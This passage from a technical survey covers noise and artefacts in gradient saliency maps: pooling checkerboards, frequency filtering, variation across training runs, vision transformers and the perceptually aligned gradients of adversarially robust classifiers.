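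Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with a test that blurs the highest-ranked regions of an image. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient in the blurring test, but worse in the weight test. This may be because most ImageNet photographs show one main object. A map that traces this object for every class will find important regions without distinguishing between classes. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring, too, produces images unlike the training data.

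They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Guided Backpropagation fails even this limited check when its map stays the same after the last layer changes, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists it as an example of sanity-check failure in 2026. A pass is much less informative. The plain gradient passes, but pure noise would too, so passing doesn't show whether the specks behind an object reflect anything the classifier uses.

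## Noise from pooling layers and initial weights

Some specks in a saliency map come from how the network is built and trained, regardless of the image. Layers that shrink the image inside the network can leave a fine grid in the gradient. A network's random initial weights can also affect its gradient after training, so two equally accurate networks may produce different maps.

### How pooling leaves a checkerboard

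Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps several times between the input and the output. Max-pooling divides a feature map into small windows and keeps only the largest value in each, while average-pooling keeps the mean. Take a 4×4 map with 2×2 windows, and a score that adds up the four pooled values:

| Row | Values | Gradient with max-pooling | Gradient with average-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
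| 1 | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2 | 5, 4.9, 1, 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 4 | 2, 7, 3, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

Max-pooling sends each window's whole gradient to its largest value, because a tiny change to any other value doesn't affect the output. This leaves isolated bright points with gaps between them. Average-pooling spreads the same total evenly across the window. With max-pooling, a slight change to the image can also move the bright points. In the upper-left window, 5 is only just larger than 4.9, so such a change could move that window's gradient to the neighbouring position.

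Convolutions that skip positions leave a similar grid. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give the example of a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time. The filter multiplies each pixel by only one weight, so one pixel in every window gets a gradient of −1 and the other three get 1, whatever the image.

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A slow fade from left to right has a low frequency, and a checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel has a very high one. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) used it in *Saliency Strikes Back* and found that gradient-based maps contain more high-frequency content than maps from methods that only alter the image and observe the prediction.

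To find the source, they followed the gradient backward through a ResNet50. The high-frequency content jumped at each downsampling step and stayed roughly stable in between. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern, so the jumps come from the architecture rather than from training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling made the jumps much smaller. They also replaced the ResNet50's strided convolutions, which skip positions, so that result doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. But the pooling change also reduced high frequencies in VGG16, which has no strided convolutions.

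### Does the classifier use the high frequencies?

A gradient predicts how the score responds to a small change ε in the image:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

Muzellec and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the gradient and measured how much worse this prediction became. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient and was lower than with a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random noise. They conclude that the high frequencies carry little information and can count as noise.

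However, a filtered gradient can be accurate for broad changes to the input but wrong for changes to particular pixels. In the 4×4 example, removing everything but the average turns the max-pooling gradient into 0.25 at every position. If all 16 values rise by 0.1, the score rises by 0.4, as both gradients predict. If only the largest value in each window rises by 0.1, the score still rises by 0.4, but the filtered gradient predicts a rise of 0.1.

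Other remedies change the backward pass. To make RectGrad maps smoother, Kim and colleagues split each pooling window's gradient among its activations in proportion to their values. In the upper-left window, the 5 would get 0.36 and the 4.9 would get 0.35, instead of 1 and 0. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses a softmax for the same purpose. Because both rules change the gradient calculation but not the network's predictions, the result is no longer the exact gradient of the classifier.

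Herdt and colleagues removed the grid by averaging four slightly shifted copies of the gradient at each downsampling convolution after the first. They then made the equivalent change to the forward pass, so that the smoother gradient was the gradient of an actual network. This lowered ResNet34's accuracy on ImageNet from 73.3% to 53.3%, and ResNet50's from 76.2% to 73.0%. At least for ResNet34, then, the smoother gradient is that of a substantially different classifier.

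Herdt and colleagues also trained smooth replacements for the downsampling layers, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.17 points. They evaluated the maps with two tests. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and the predicted probability should fall quickly. Insertion adds these pixels first to a blurred image, and the probability should rise quickly. With the replacements, DeepLIFT maps of hidden layers had insertion scores 2.1% higher on average, which is better, but deletion scores 11.8% higher, which is worse. They suggest that the original network depends on some pixels more than their neighbours because of its downsampling, in which case part of the grid in the maps correctly reflects how the network works.

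### FORGrad: filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, applies a Fourier transform to the gradient, removes frequencies above a cut-off and transforms the result back. Using 1,280 ImageNet photographs, they tested cut-offs from 224, which leaves the gradient unfiltered, down to almost zero, and kept the one with the highest faithfulness score (insertion minus deletion). The best cut-off varied, so they chose one for each combination of network and saliency method.

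They then scored the maps on 1,280 other photographs. The arrows show the change from unfiltered to filtered gradients, and ViT is a vision transformer:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
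| RISE (uses no gradient) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Filtering helped most on ResNet50, but it lowered the score of Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the prediction, still scored highest on ResNet50. But it took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 48 for filtered SmoothGrad and 0.9 for the filtered plain gradient.

Some gain is unsurprising, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise the same score. Another measure, the correlation between the map's values and the effect of blanking random sets of pixels, hardly changed (0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient). They object that this measure favours scattered maps, since it gave 0.31 to randomly scattered points and only 0.14 to a random blob. The faithfulness score did not favour blobs, but it does depend on what replaces the missing pixels. When random noise replaced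 them, SmoothGrad's score rose only from 0.18 to 0.21, although the plain gradient's still rose from 0.17 to 0.28.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel reported smaller gains in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026). FORGrad raised the score of the plain gradient from 0.294 to 0.308 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. The caption names ResNet50 as the network, but the unfiltered scores match the paper's averages over ResNet50, ConvNeXt, VGG16 and a ViT, so the filtered scores are probably averages too. RISE averaged 0.422. Møller and colleagues' own method, which trains a second network to rank pixels so as to maximise this kind of score, averaged 0.494.

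### Random weights that survive training

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers. Training changes a weight only if the change affects the loss on the training images. Take a linear classifier with two pixels:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the second pixel is 0 in every training image. The derivative of the loss with respect to w₂ contains the factor x₂, so it is always zero and w₂ keeps its initial value. Two networks might end up with the weights (1, 0.8) and (1, −0.5). Both networks give the same score to each training image, but their saliency maps differ at the second pixel.

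*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a similar result for small non-linear networks. If the training data vary only in some directions, the components of the first-layer weights in the other directions stay at their initial values, and the gradient in those directions can be large. This may also be why Kim and colleagues' fixed patch stayed bright. According to *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022), adding noise in the unused directions can reduce these weights if there are enough training data. Weight decay, a common training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, would also reduce them.

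Real photographs vary in far more directions, so training is likely to leave few weights untouched. But training from different initial weights can also produce different solutions that work about equally well.

### Measuring the variation between networks

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), measured how much maps vary between training runs. They trained 30 copies of each network with different random starting weights and computed a map from every copy for the same image. With μ for the average map and σ for the standard deviation at each pixel, their signal-to-noise ratio is

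SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. A ratio below 1 means that the variation between networks is larger than the average map. These are the ratios for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
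| Grad-CAM (top layer) | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

The ResNet18 copies all had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, but the variation in their gradients was about 70% larger than the average map. For one picture of a golf ball, the areas highlighted for different copies hardly overlapped. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients, so the third row should be compared with the second. Averaging over noisy images brought no improvement here, although the two rows come from different samples of images. Only Grad-CAM's coarse maps had a ratio above 1.

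The name "initialisation noise" is too narrow, because much of the variation comes from other random choices during training, such as the order of the images. When Woerl and colleagues gave all the ResNet18 copies the same starting weights, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. In experiments with small networks on pictures of clothing, wider layers raised the ratio, while more layers, ReLUs and max-pooling lowered it.

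Their remedy is to average the maps of many separately trained networks. The remaining noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks raise the ratio about 5.5-fold and 50 about sevenfold. For the plain gradient on ResNet18, 30 networks would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2. The drawback is having to train all those networks.

*NoiseGrad* takes less computation because it adds noise to the weights of a single trained network. *NoiseGrad* presents the altered networks as a rough substitute for a Bayesian ensemble, a collection of networks that all fit the data plausibly. But their weights all vary around those from one training run. In the two-pixel classifier, multiplying w₂ = 0.8 by random numbers with mean 1 gives an average of 0.8, so the leftover initial weight stays in the map. Averaging over separately trained networks would bring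 that weight's average close to zero, because initial weights are as often negative as positive. Woerl and colleagues mention that more efficient ways to sample ensembles exist, but they tested only simple averaging.

### What each remedy averages

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, FORGrad smooths a single gradient across neighbouring pixels, and Woerl and colleagues average over training runs. These remedies can't replace one another. Noise on the image can change which value in a pooling window is largest, so SmoothGrad should reduce some of the pattern that max-pooling leaves. But in Herdt and colleagues' filter example, the gradient is the same for every image, so SmoothGrad would leave the grid unchanged. Grids that persist in this way may be why filtering still improved SmoothGrad's maps on ResNet50. SmoothGrad also can't remove the leftover weight w₂, which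 is the same for every image too.

These causes can occur together. A network's gradient can fluctuate sharply, its downsampling layers can produce a grid pattern, its final weights can depend on their initial values, and it can also rely on the background. The experiments on clothing even suggest that max-pooling adds to the variation between networks.

Removing variation between networks differs from removing gradient noise, because each map may be accurate for its own network. Woerl and colleagues suspect that part of the variation comes from networks relying on different features of the same class. Suppose that one network in 30 recognises golf balls by the grass. Its map would correctly highlight the grass, but averaging all 30 maps would almost hide it. This matters less to Woerl and colleagues, who want to learn which features of the data are associated with a class, such as signs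 of disease in tissue samples.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no max-pooling, and there is some evidence that high frequencies affect their gradients less. In Muzellec and colleagues' experiments, FORGrad barely changed most ViT scores, although SmoothGrad still gained 0.06. In Møller and colleagues' comparison, RISE scored higher than Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 (0.568 to 0.397) but lower on ViT (0.336 to 0.456). *COSE* (2023) also found saliency maps generally more coherent on transformers than on convolutional networks. It judged coherence by whether maps stay consistent when the image changes but the prediction doesn't, and change when the prediction does. This criterion doesn't measure whether the highlights lie on the object.

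Maps from transformers, however, can show grid patterns of their own. A ViT multiplies each patch of the image, often 16×16 pixels, by the same matrix of weights. Bacha and George found a visible patch structure in gradient-based maps from a ViT and trace it to this step. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports a fine texture in maps from Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. The texture lines up with the windows, but the paper bases this only on visual inspection.

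Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, designed a remedy for these patterns. They treat each layer as a set of weights that depends on the input, multiplied by that input. With a single number x and weight a(x), the output is a(x)·x and its derivative is

a(x) + a′(x)·x

DAVE keeps the first term and drops the second, which Wróbel and colleagues consider unstable. It then repeats the calculation for slightly rotated or shifted copies of the image with added noise, undoes the rotation or shift in each result, and averages the results. The object lines up across the results but the patch grid doesn't, so averaging fades the grid. The dropped term can reflect a pixel's real influence, though, since changing a pixel may change which parts of the image the transformer attends to.

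It is less clear whether maps from transformers vary as much between training runs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes such variation as a known problem, but its stability tests used ResNet50 and Inception v3, both convolutional networks. Woerl and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. The argument about untouched weights should apply to transformers too, because a pixel pattern that never occurs in the training patches provides no training signal to change the weights that respond to it.

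## Why robust models have gradients that resemble the image

Researchers developed adversarial training to stop small, deliberate changes to an image from fooling a classifier. Networks trained this way also produce gradient saliency maps that show recognisable outlines from the image, without averaging or filtering afterwards.

### Training against worst-case changes

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average over the training images x and their labels y. The loss is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. Adversarial training, as Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulate it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, minimises the loss on the most harmful version of each image:

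min_θ E[ max_{δ∈Δ} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is a change to the image and Δ is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum is the training that defends against it.

Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attack works like this:

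1. Add a small random change to the image, within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε away from the original, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the correction in step 4:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y; θ)) )

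Training then updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Each update requires a new attack, which makes adversarial training slow. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

An ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any single value, while an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.314 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the attack can change all 3,072 values in an image by 0.016, which gives a Euclidean length of 0.87. Under the ℓ2 budget, it can change one value by 0.314, or all of them by about 0.006.

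Large gradients help an attacker, so adversarial training penalizes them. In the two-pixel example, where the score is x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂), raising the background pixel from 0 to 0.03 raises the score by 0.1, while the same change to the object pixel raises it by only 0.03. An attack would therefore mostly exploit the sine term. Training would flatten that term in the classifier itself, whereas SmoothGrad only smooths its effect on the map.

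### Outlines without averaging

Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet with broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel, only scaling and clipping the values for display. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would notice.

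Researchers call gradients that resemble the image perceptually aligned. They also use the term for the result of following the gradient for many steps. Tsipras and colleagues changed test images to raise the loss, with an ℓ2 budget of 40 on ImageNet, 40 times the budget used in training. The resulting images looked like noisy versions of the originals for ordinary networks, but for robust networks they took on features of another class and could often pass for examples of it.

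Their explanation is that people ignore small changes to the pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore them will process images more like people do. They call these experiments only exploratory. The argument makes the result plausible, but doesn't explain why the gradients should show outlines in particular.

The same paper gives a simple model of how robust training changes which features a classifier uses. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.04y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches the label more than 99.9% of the time.

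An attack that shifts every weak feature by 0.08 towards the wrong label makes their average wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because a shift of 0.08 can't turn +1 into −1. For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% with one. Adversarial training gives 95% in both cases.

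If these features were pixels, a classifier that averaged the weak ones would have a saliency map with a faint, even haze over 10,000 pixels, while the robust classifier's map would have one bright point. The haze would look like gradient noise, but both maps would correctly show where their classifiers got their accuracy.

### Robustness from random noise

Adversarial training is not the only way to get these gradients. In randomised smoothing, a classifier predicts from the average output of a network over many copies of the image with noise of level σ. The averaging comes with a guarantee. If the averaged probabilities of the top two classes are p₁ and p₂, no change with a Euclidean length of less than

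(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this length is about 0.64.

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They had trained the network on images with random noise, as Smilkov and colleagues had done for SmoothGrad, and set σ to 0.5. Starting from a photograph, they took 300 gradient steps towards a randomly chosen class, again with an ℓ2 budget of 40. The resulting images resembled the chosen class, much like those from an adversarially trained network. With σ = 1 the steps tended to produce one coherent object, and with σ = 0.25 they scattered pieces of it across the image.

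This suggests that robustness itself leads to aligned gradients, however the classifier became robust. But Kaur and colleagues also averaged the gradient they followed over 20 noisy copies of the image, which is what SmoothGrad does. The ordinary network in their comparison had neither the noisy training nor the averaging, so either could explain the difference. When they used a single noisy copy per step, the images looked only slightly less developed. This is only weak evidence that the training was the cause, because 300 steps with new noise each time still average over many noisy copies.

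*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a possible reason why the training matters. It derives how the loss changes with the amount of Gaussian noise added to the training images, and finds a term that aligns gradients.

### Alignment between image and gradient

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, turned the resemblance into a number. For an image x and a class score Ψ, they define the alignment as

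α(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖

The inner product ⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩ is the sum of each pixel multiplied by its gradient. Dividing this sum by the gradient's length gives a value that, for a given image, depends only on the gradient's direction and is largest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image.

They define robustness as the distance from the image to the nearest point where the prediction changes. For a linear classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of ⟨x, z⟩, this distance is |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖. The gradient of the score is z, so robustness and alignment are the same number. Take an image with an object pixel of 0.8 and a background pixel of 0.6, and three classifiers with weights of equal length:

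| Weights (object, background) | Score | Robustness and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| (5, 0) | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| (4, −3) | 1.4 | 0.28 |

All three classifiers make the same prediction. The first is the most robust on this image, and its gradient is the whole image, including the background, scaled by five. The second uses only the object, so its gradient is less aligned with the image.

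A constant term is enough to break the equality. Adding 3 to the third classifier's score raises its robustness from 0.28 to 4.4/5 = 0.88, while its gradient and alignment stay the same. Deep networks have many such constants, called biases. For ReLU networks, Etmann and colleagues derive the bound

ρ̃(x) ≤ |⟨x, g†⟩| / ‖g†‖ + |β†| / ‖g†‖

Here ρ̃ is the robustness estimated from a linear approximation, g† is the gradient of the difference between the winning score and that of its closest rival, and β† is the part of that difference that comes from the biases. The first term is the alignment of g† with the image. A standard saliency map shows the gradient of the winning score alone, which may point in a different direction from g† and so adds another error term. The link between robustness and the map is therefore weak when the biases matter a lot or the two gradients differ.

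They tested this with networks made robust by penalizing the size of the loss gradient rather than by adversarial training. They varied the penalty to produce 16 networks for MNIST and a series of ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, and attacked 1,000 images per network. The median alignment rose with the median robustness across the ImageNet networks, but on MNIST it rose at first and then levelled off.

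Among individual images, those with higher alignment were also harder to attack on MNIST, but on ImageNet, Etmann and colleagues found no visible correlation within any of their networks. The alignment formula takes the absolute value of the inner product, so a gradient that resembles the photograph's negative also counts as aligned. On ImageNet, the inner product was negative about as often as positive, so the rising median only means that its values spread further from zero.

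They conclude that the link is stronger in networks that behave more like linear ones. The penalty seems to have made the ImageNet networks more linear, since the alignment term's share of the bound rose from below 55% to almost 85%. On MNIST, the share fell as the networks became more robust, which fits the levelling off.

The measure also depends on how the image encodes brightness. Black pixels with a value of 0 add nothing to the inner product, so any gradient on a black background lowers the alignment. On a white background, the same gradient can raise it. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

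### Gradients near the set of natural images

Photographs fill only a tiny region, called the image manifold, in the space of all possible pixel combinations. Most of the rest looks like static. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) proposes that adversarial training keeps the loss gradient close to this manifold, so that following the gradient turns one plausible image into another.

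To measure this, they trained a generative network to compress images and rebuild them. The network rebuilds ordinary images well but not static, so they used the distance between an image and its rebuilt version to estimate how far the image lies from the manifold. They then attacked ordinary and robust networks on MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. On all three, the altered images lay closer to the manifold for robust networks, and closer still for those trained against attacks with a larger budget.

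The experiment measures the end point of a 40-step attack with a large budget. Kim and colleagues treat the difference between this end point and the original image as the loss gradient. For a non-linear network, this difference only approximates the gradient, because the gradient can change at every step.

They also suggest why adversarial training has this effect. An ordinary network can place its decision boundary at a slant, so that a small step in a direction in which the data hardly vary changes the prediction but moves the input off the data manifold. In a test with two elongated clouds of points in a plane, adversarial training reduced the slant, and allowing larger perturbations reduced it further. Because the gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, it then pointed from one cloud towards the other.

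The linear classifier w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows the same effect when the second pixel is 0 in every training image. Ordinary training leaves w₂ at its initial value, say 0.8, but an attack can change the second pixel. If w₁ is 1 and each pixel may change by 0.1, the attack can shift the score by 0.18, compared with 0.10 if w₂ were 0. Adversarial training therefore favours a smaller w₂, which turns the gradient towards the direction in which the images vary.

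Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) made this idea more precise in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They explain aligned gradients by off-manifold robustness, which means that the model's output changes less when the input moves off the manifold than when it moves along it. In the linear example, this means that w₂ is small compared with w₁. They show that off-manifold robustness in general makes the gradient lie approximately on the manifold, and that the best possible classifier for a given data distribution is off-manifold robust.

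They found it in networks trained with a gradient penalty, with randomised smoothing and with adversarial training. This would explain why such different methods all produce recognisable gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct training images, still draws on this account.

On this account, more robustness isn't always better. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish a weak regime, a regime close to the best possible classifier, and an excessive one. An excessively robust model also becomes insensitive to changes along the manifold, including those that turn one class into another, so both accuracy and alignment get worse.

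### The cost in accuracy

Robust networks usually classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary networks do. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, report 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary ResNet-18. Adversarial training lowered this to 93.4% with their smallest ℓ∞ budget and to 86.3% with a budget eight times as large. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same budgets lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 69.4% and 54.4%, respectively.

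Kim and colleagues tested whether better gradients also come with lower accuracy. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of perturbation sizes and scored their loss gradients with two tests: ROAR, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and retrains the network, and its reverse, which keeps those pixels. The scores generally rose with the perturbation size used in training and fell as accuracy rose, except for the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks in the reverse test.

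They take the higher scores as evidence that the gradients better reflect what the robust networks have learned. ROAR can't fully support this, because it tests the map on a newly trained network. It also tends to give higher scores to maps that mark connected areas. This may be one reason ℓ2-trained networks scored slightly better than ℓ∞-trained ones, whose gradients Kim and colleagues describe as less smooth.

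It is unclear whether the loss of accuracy is inevitable. It is inevitable in the model with 10,000 weak features, where no classifier can be both robust and more than 99% accurate. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that this is not true of standard image data, because images from different classes are rarely close enough to force a trade-off. It therefore attributes the loss to current training methods.

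### Adding the same function to every score

Most of these results concern the gradient of the loss, but a gradient saliency map usually shows the gradient of a class score. The two are related by

∇L = Σⱼ pⱼ∇Sⱼ − ∇S_y

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and y is the correct class. Kim and colleagues expect most findings about one to hold for the other, since the loss gradient is a combination of score gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this can fail completely.

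Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged. But every score gradient changes by ∇g, which can be anything. Suppose two classes have the scores x₁ and −x₁, where x₁ is the object pixel, and the background pixel x₂ has no effect. Adding 5x₂ to both scores changes the first class's gradient from (1, 0) to (1, 5). The map now shows the background pixel as five times as bright as the object pixel, although it still has no influence on the prediction. SmoothGrad would not help, because the gradient is the same in every noisy copy.

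*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. After such a deliberate alteration, heat maps computed from the scores consistently highlighted the upper left corner, regardless of the image, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

A network can be very robust and still have arbitrary score gradients, because adversarial training, like standard training, optimises only the loss. In practice, robust networks' score gradients do seem to have structure, since Kaur and colleagues followed them and got recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret consider it an open question why score gradients are informative at all when training doesn't require them to be. Mapping the gradient of the difference between two scores avoids this arbitrariness, as does mapping the gradient of the log class probability,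 which Zhang and Zhu used.

### Does an aligned gradient make a model robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the converse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* They trained classifiers without adversarial examples, but added a term to the objective that rewards perceptually aligned gradients. These classifiers were significantly more robust than ordinary ones, and robustness increased with alignment.

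For a linear classifier without a constant term, alignment and robustness are equal, so greater alignment always means greater robustness. For a deep network, training for alignment may also shrink the gradients, which makes the network more robust whether or not they resemble the image. Etmann and colleagues had suggested their own alignment penalty and warned that the effect of smaller gradients could be mistaken for the effect of alignment.

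The converse, that aligned gradients imply robustness, can't hold for every kind of gradient. The third linear classifier from the table can be written as two scores, 4x₁ − 3x₂ and its negative. Adding 50‖x‖² to both scores adds 100x, a bright copy of the image, to each gradient. For the image (0.8, 0.6), the first score's gradient changes from (4, −3) to (84, 57), and its alignment rises from 0.28 to 0.999. Both scores increase by the same amount, so the classifier's predictions don't change and it is no more robust. The claim by Ganz and colleagues is therefore best read as one about training. Rewarding aligned gradients tends to produce robust networks, but an aligned score gradient doesn't prove that a given network is robust.

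### What robust models still accept as a cat

Gradients computed at photographs show only how a model behaves near those photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. They collected examples by starting from random static and following the gradient until the network reached that confidence.

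They then estimated how many independent directions these images vary in, using the participation ratio:

d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance in direction j. If the images vary equally in two directions and in no others, d is 2. If the variance is nine times as large in one direction as in the other, d is 100/82, or about 1.2.

Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class have a ratio of about 10, out of a possible 3,072. For an ordinary network, the images that it confidently assigns to a class have a ratio of about 3,060, so they vary in almost every possible direction. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robustness rose, but even the most robust still averaged about 250. These are some of the values for single classes, where robust accuracy means accuracy under attack:

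| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Images reached from static |
|---|---|---|
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Not recognisable |
| 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Recognisable for these two classes |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Recognisable for these three classes |

The directions in which these images vary matched those of natural images barely better than chance. The robust networks' images had a more natural balance of coarse and fine detail, but it still did not match that of photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that even the best networks remain badly misaligned with human perception.

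This is consistent with the earlier results about gradients. In the linear example with an unused second pixel, suppose training has reduced w₂ to exactly 0. The gradient then points along the manifold. But the classifier ignores the second pixel and accepts any value there, so the images it accepts vary in two directions, while the real ones vary in only one. Similarly, a network can have a recognisable gradient at a photograph of a cat and still classify many patches of static as cats.

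The 0.9 threshold may make the robust networks look worse, however. They typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of only 60 to 70%, so the test uses images that they classify with unusually high confidence.

### Resembling the image and highlighting the object

A gradient can resemble the image and still highlight the background. If a dog stands in front of a fence, the outlines of both the dog and the boards are part of the image's structure. A map that traced both would look far better than scattered specks, and most people would call it perceptually aligned. It would still not be visually coherent, because some of its highlights would lie on the fence.

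The proposed explanations don't rule out a gradient map that highlights the background. Etmann and colleagues measure alignment over every pixel of the image, and in the linear example it was highest for the classifier that used the background. The manifold explanation concerns whole photographs, including their backgrounds. Making the waves behind a ship slightly sharper keeps the image plausible, so a gradient that highlights the waves can lie on the manifold.

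Even the best possible classifier would use the background if it helped to predict the label, and Xiao and colleagues found that it does help on ImageNet. Such a classifier's gradient on the water behind a ship would be faithful, perceptually aligned and on the manifold, but it would fail the test of visual coherence.

Testing whether robust training moves the highlights onto the object requires comparing the maps with an outline of the object. Tsipras, Etmann, Kim and their colleagues instead compared the gradients with the whole image or with a model of natural images, or judged them by eye.

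## Sparsity and stability under adversarial training

Adversarial training tends to make gradient saliency maps sparse, meaning that a few pixels account for most of the map's total value. A sparse map looks cleaner because it has fewer bright specks, but those that remain can still lie on the background. They can also move when the image changes slightly, so researchers measure a map's stability as well as its sparsity.

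### Measuring sparsity

A common measure of sparsity is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Take the absolute values of a map's d entries, sort them from smallest to largest, and write φ₍ₖ₎ for the k-th value. The index is

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (φ₍ₖ₎ / ‖φ‖₁) × (d − k + 0.5)/d

where ‖φ‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. With five pixels, the factors (d − k + 0.5)/d are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1:

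| Sorted values of five pixels | Gini index |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 | 0.52 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 8 | 0.68 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.80 |

The maximum is 1 − 1/d, which is 0.8 for five pixels and practically 1 for a photograph.

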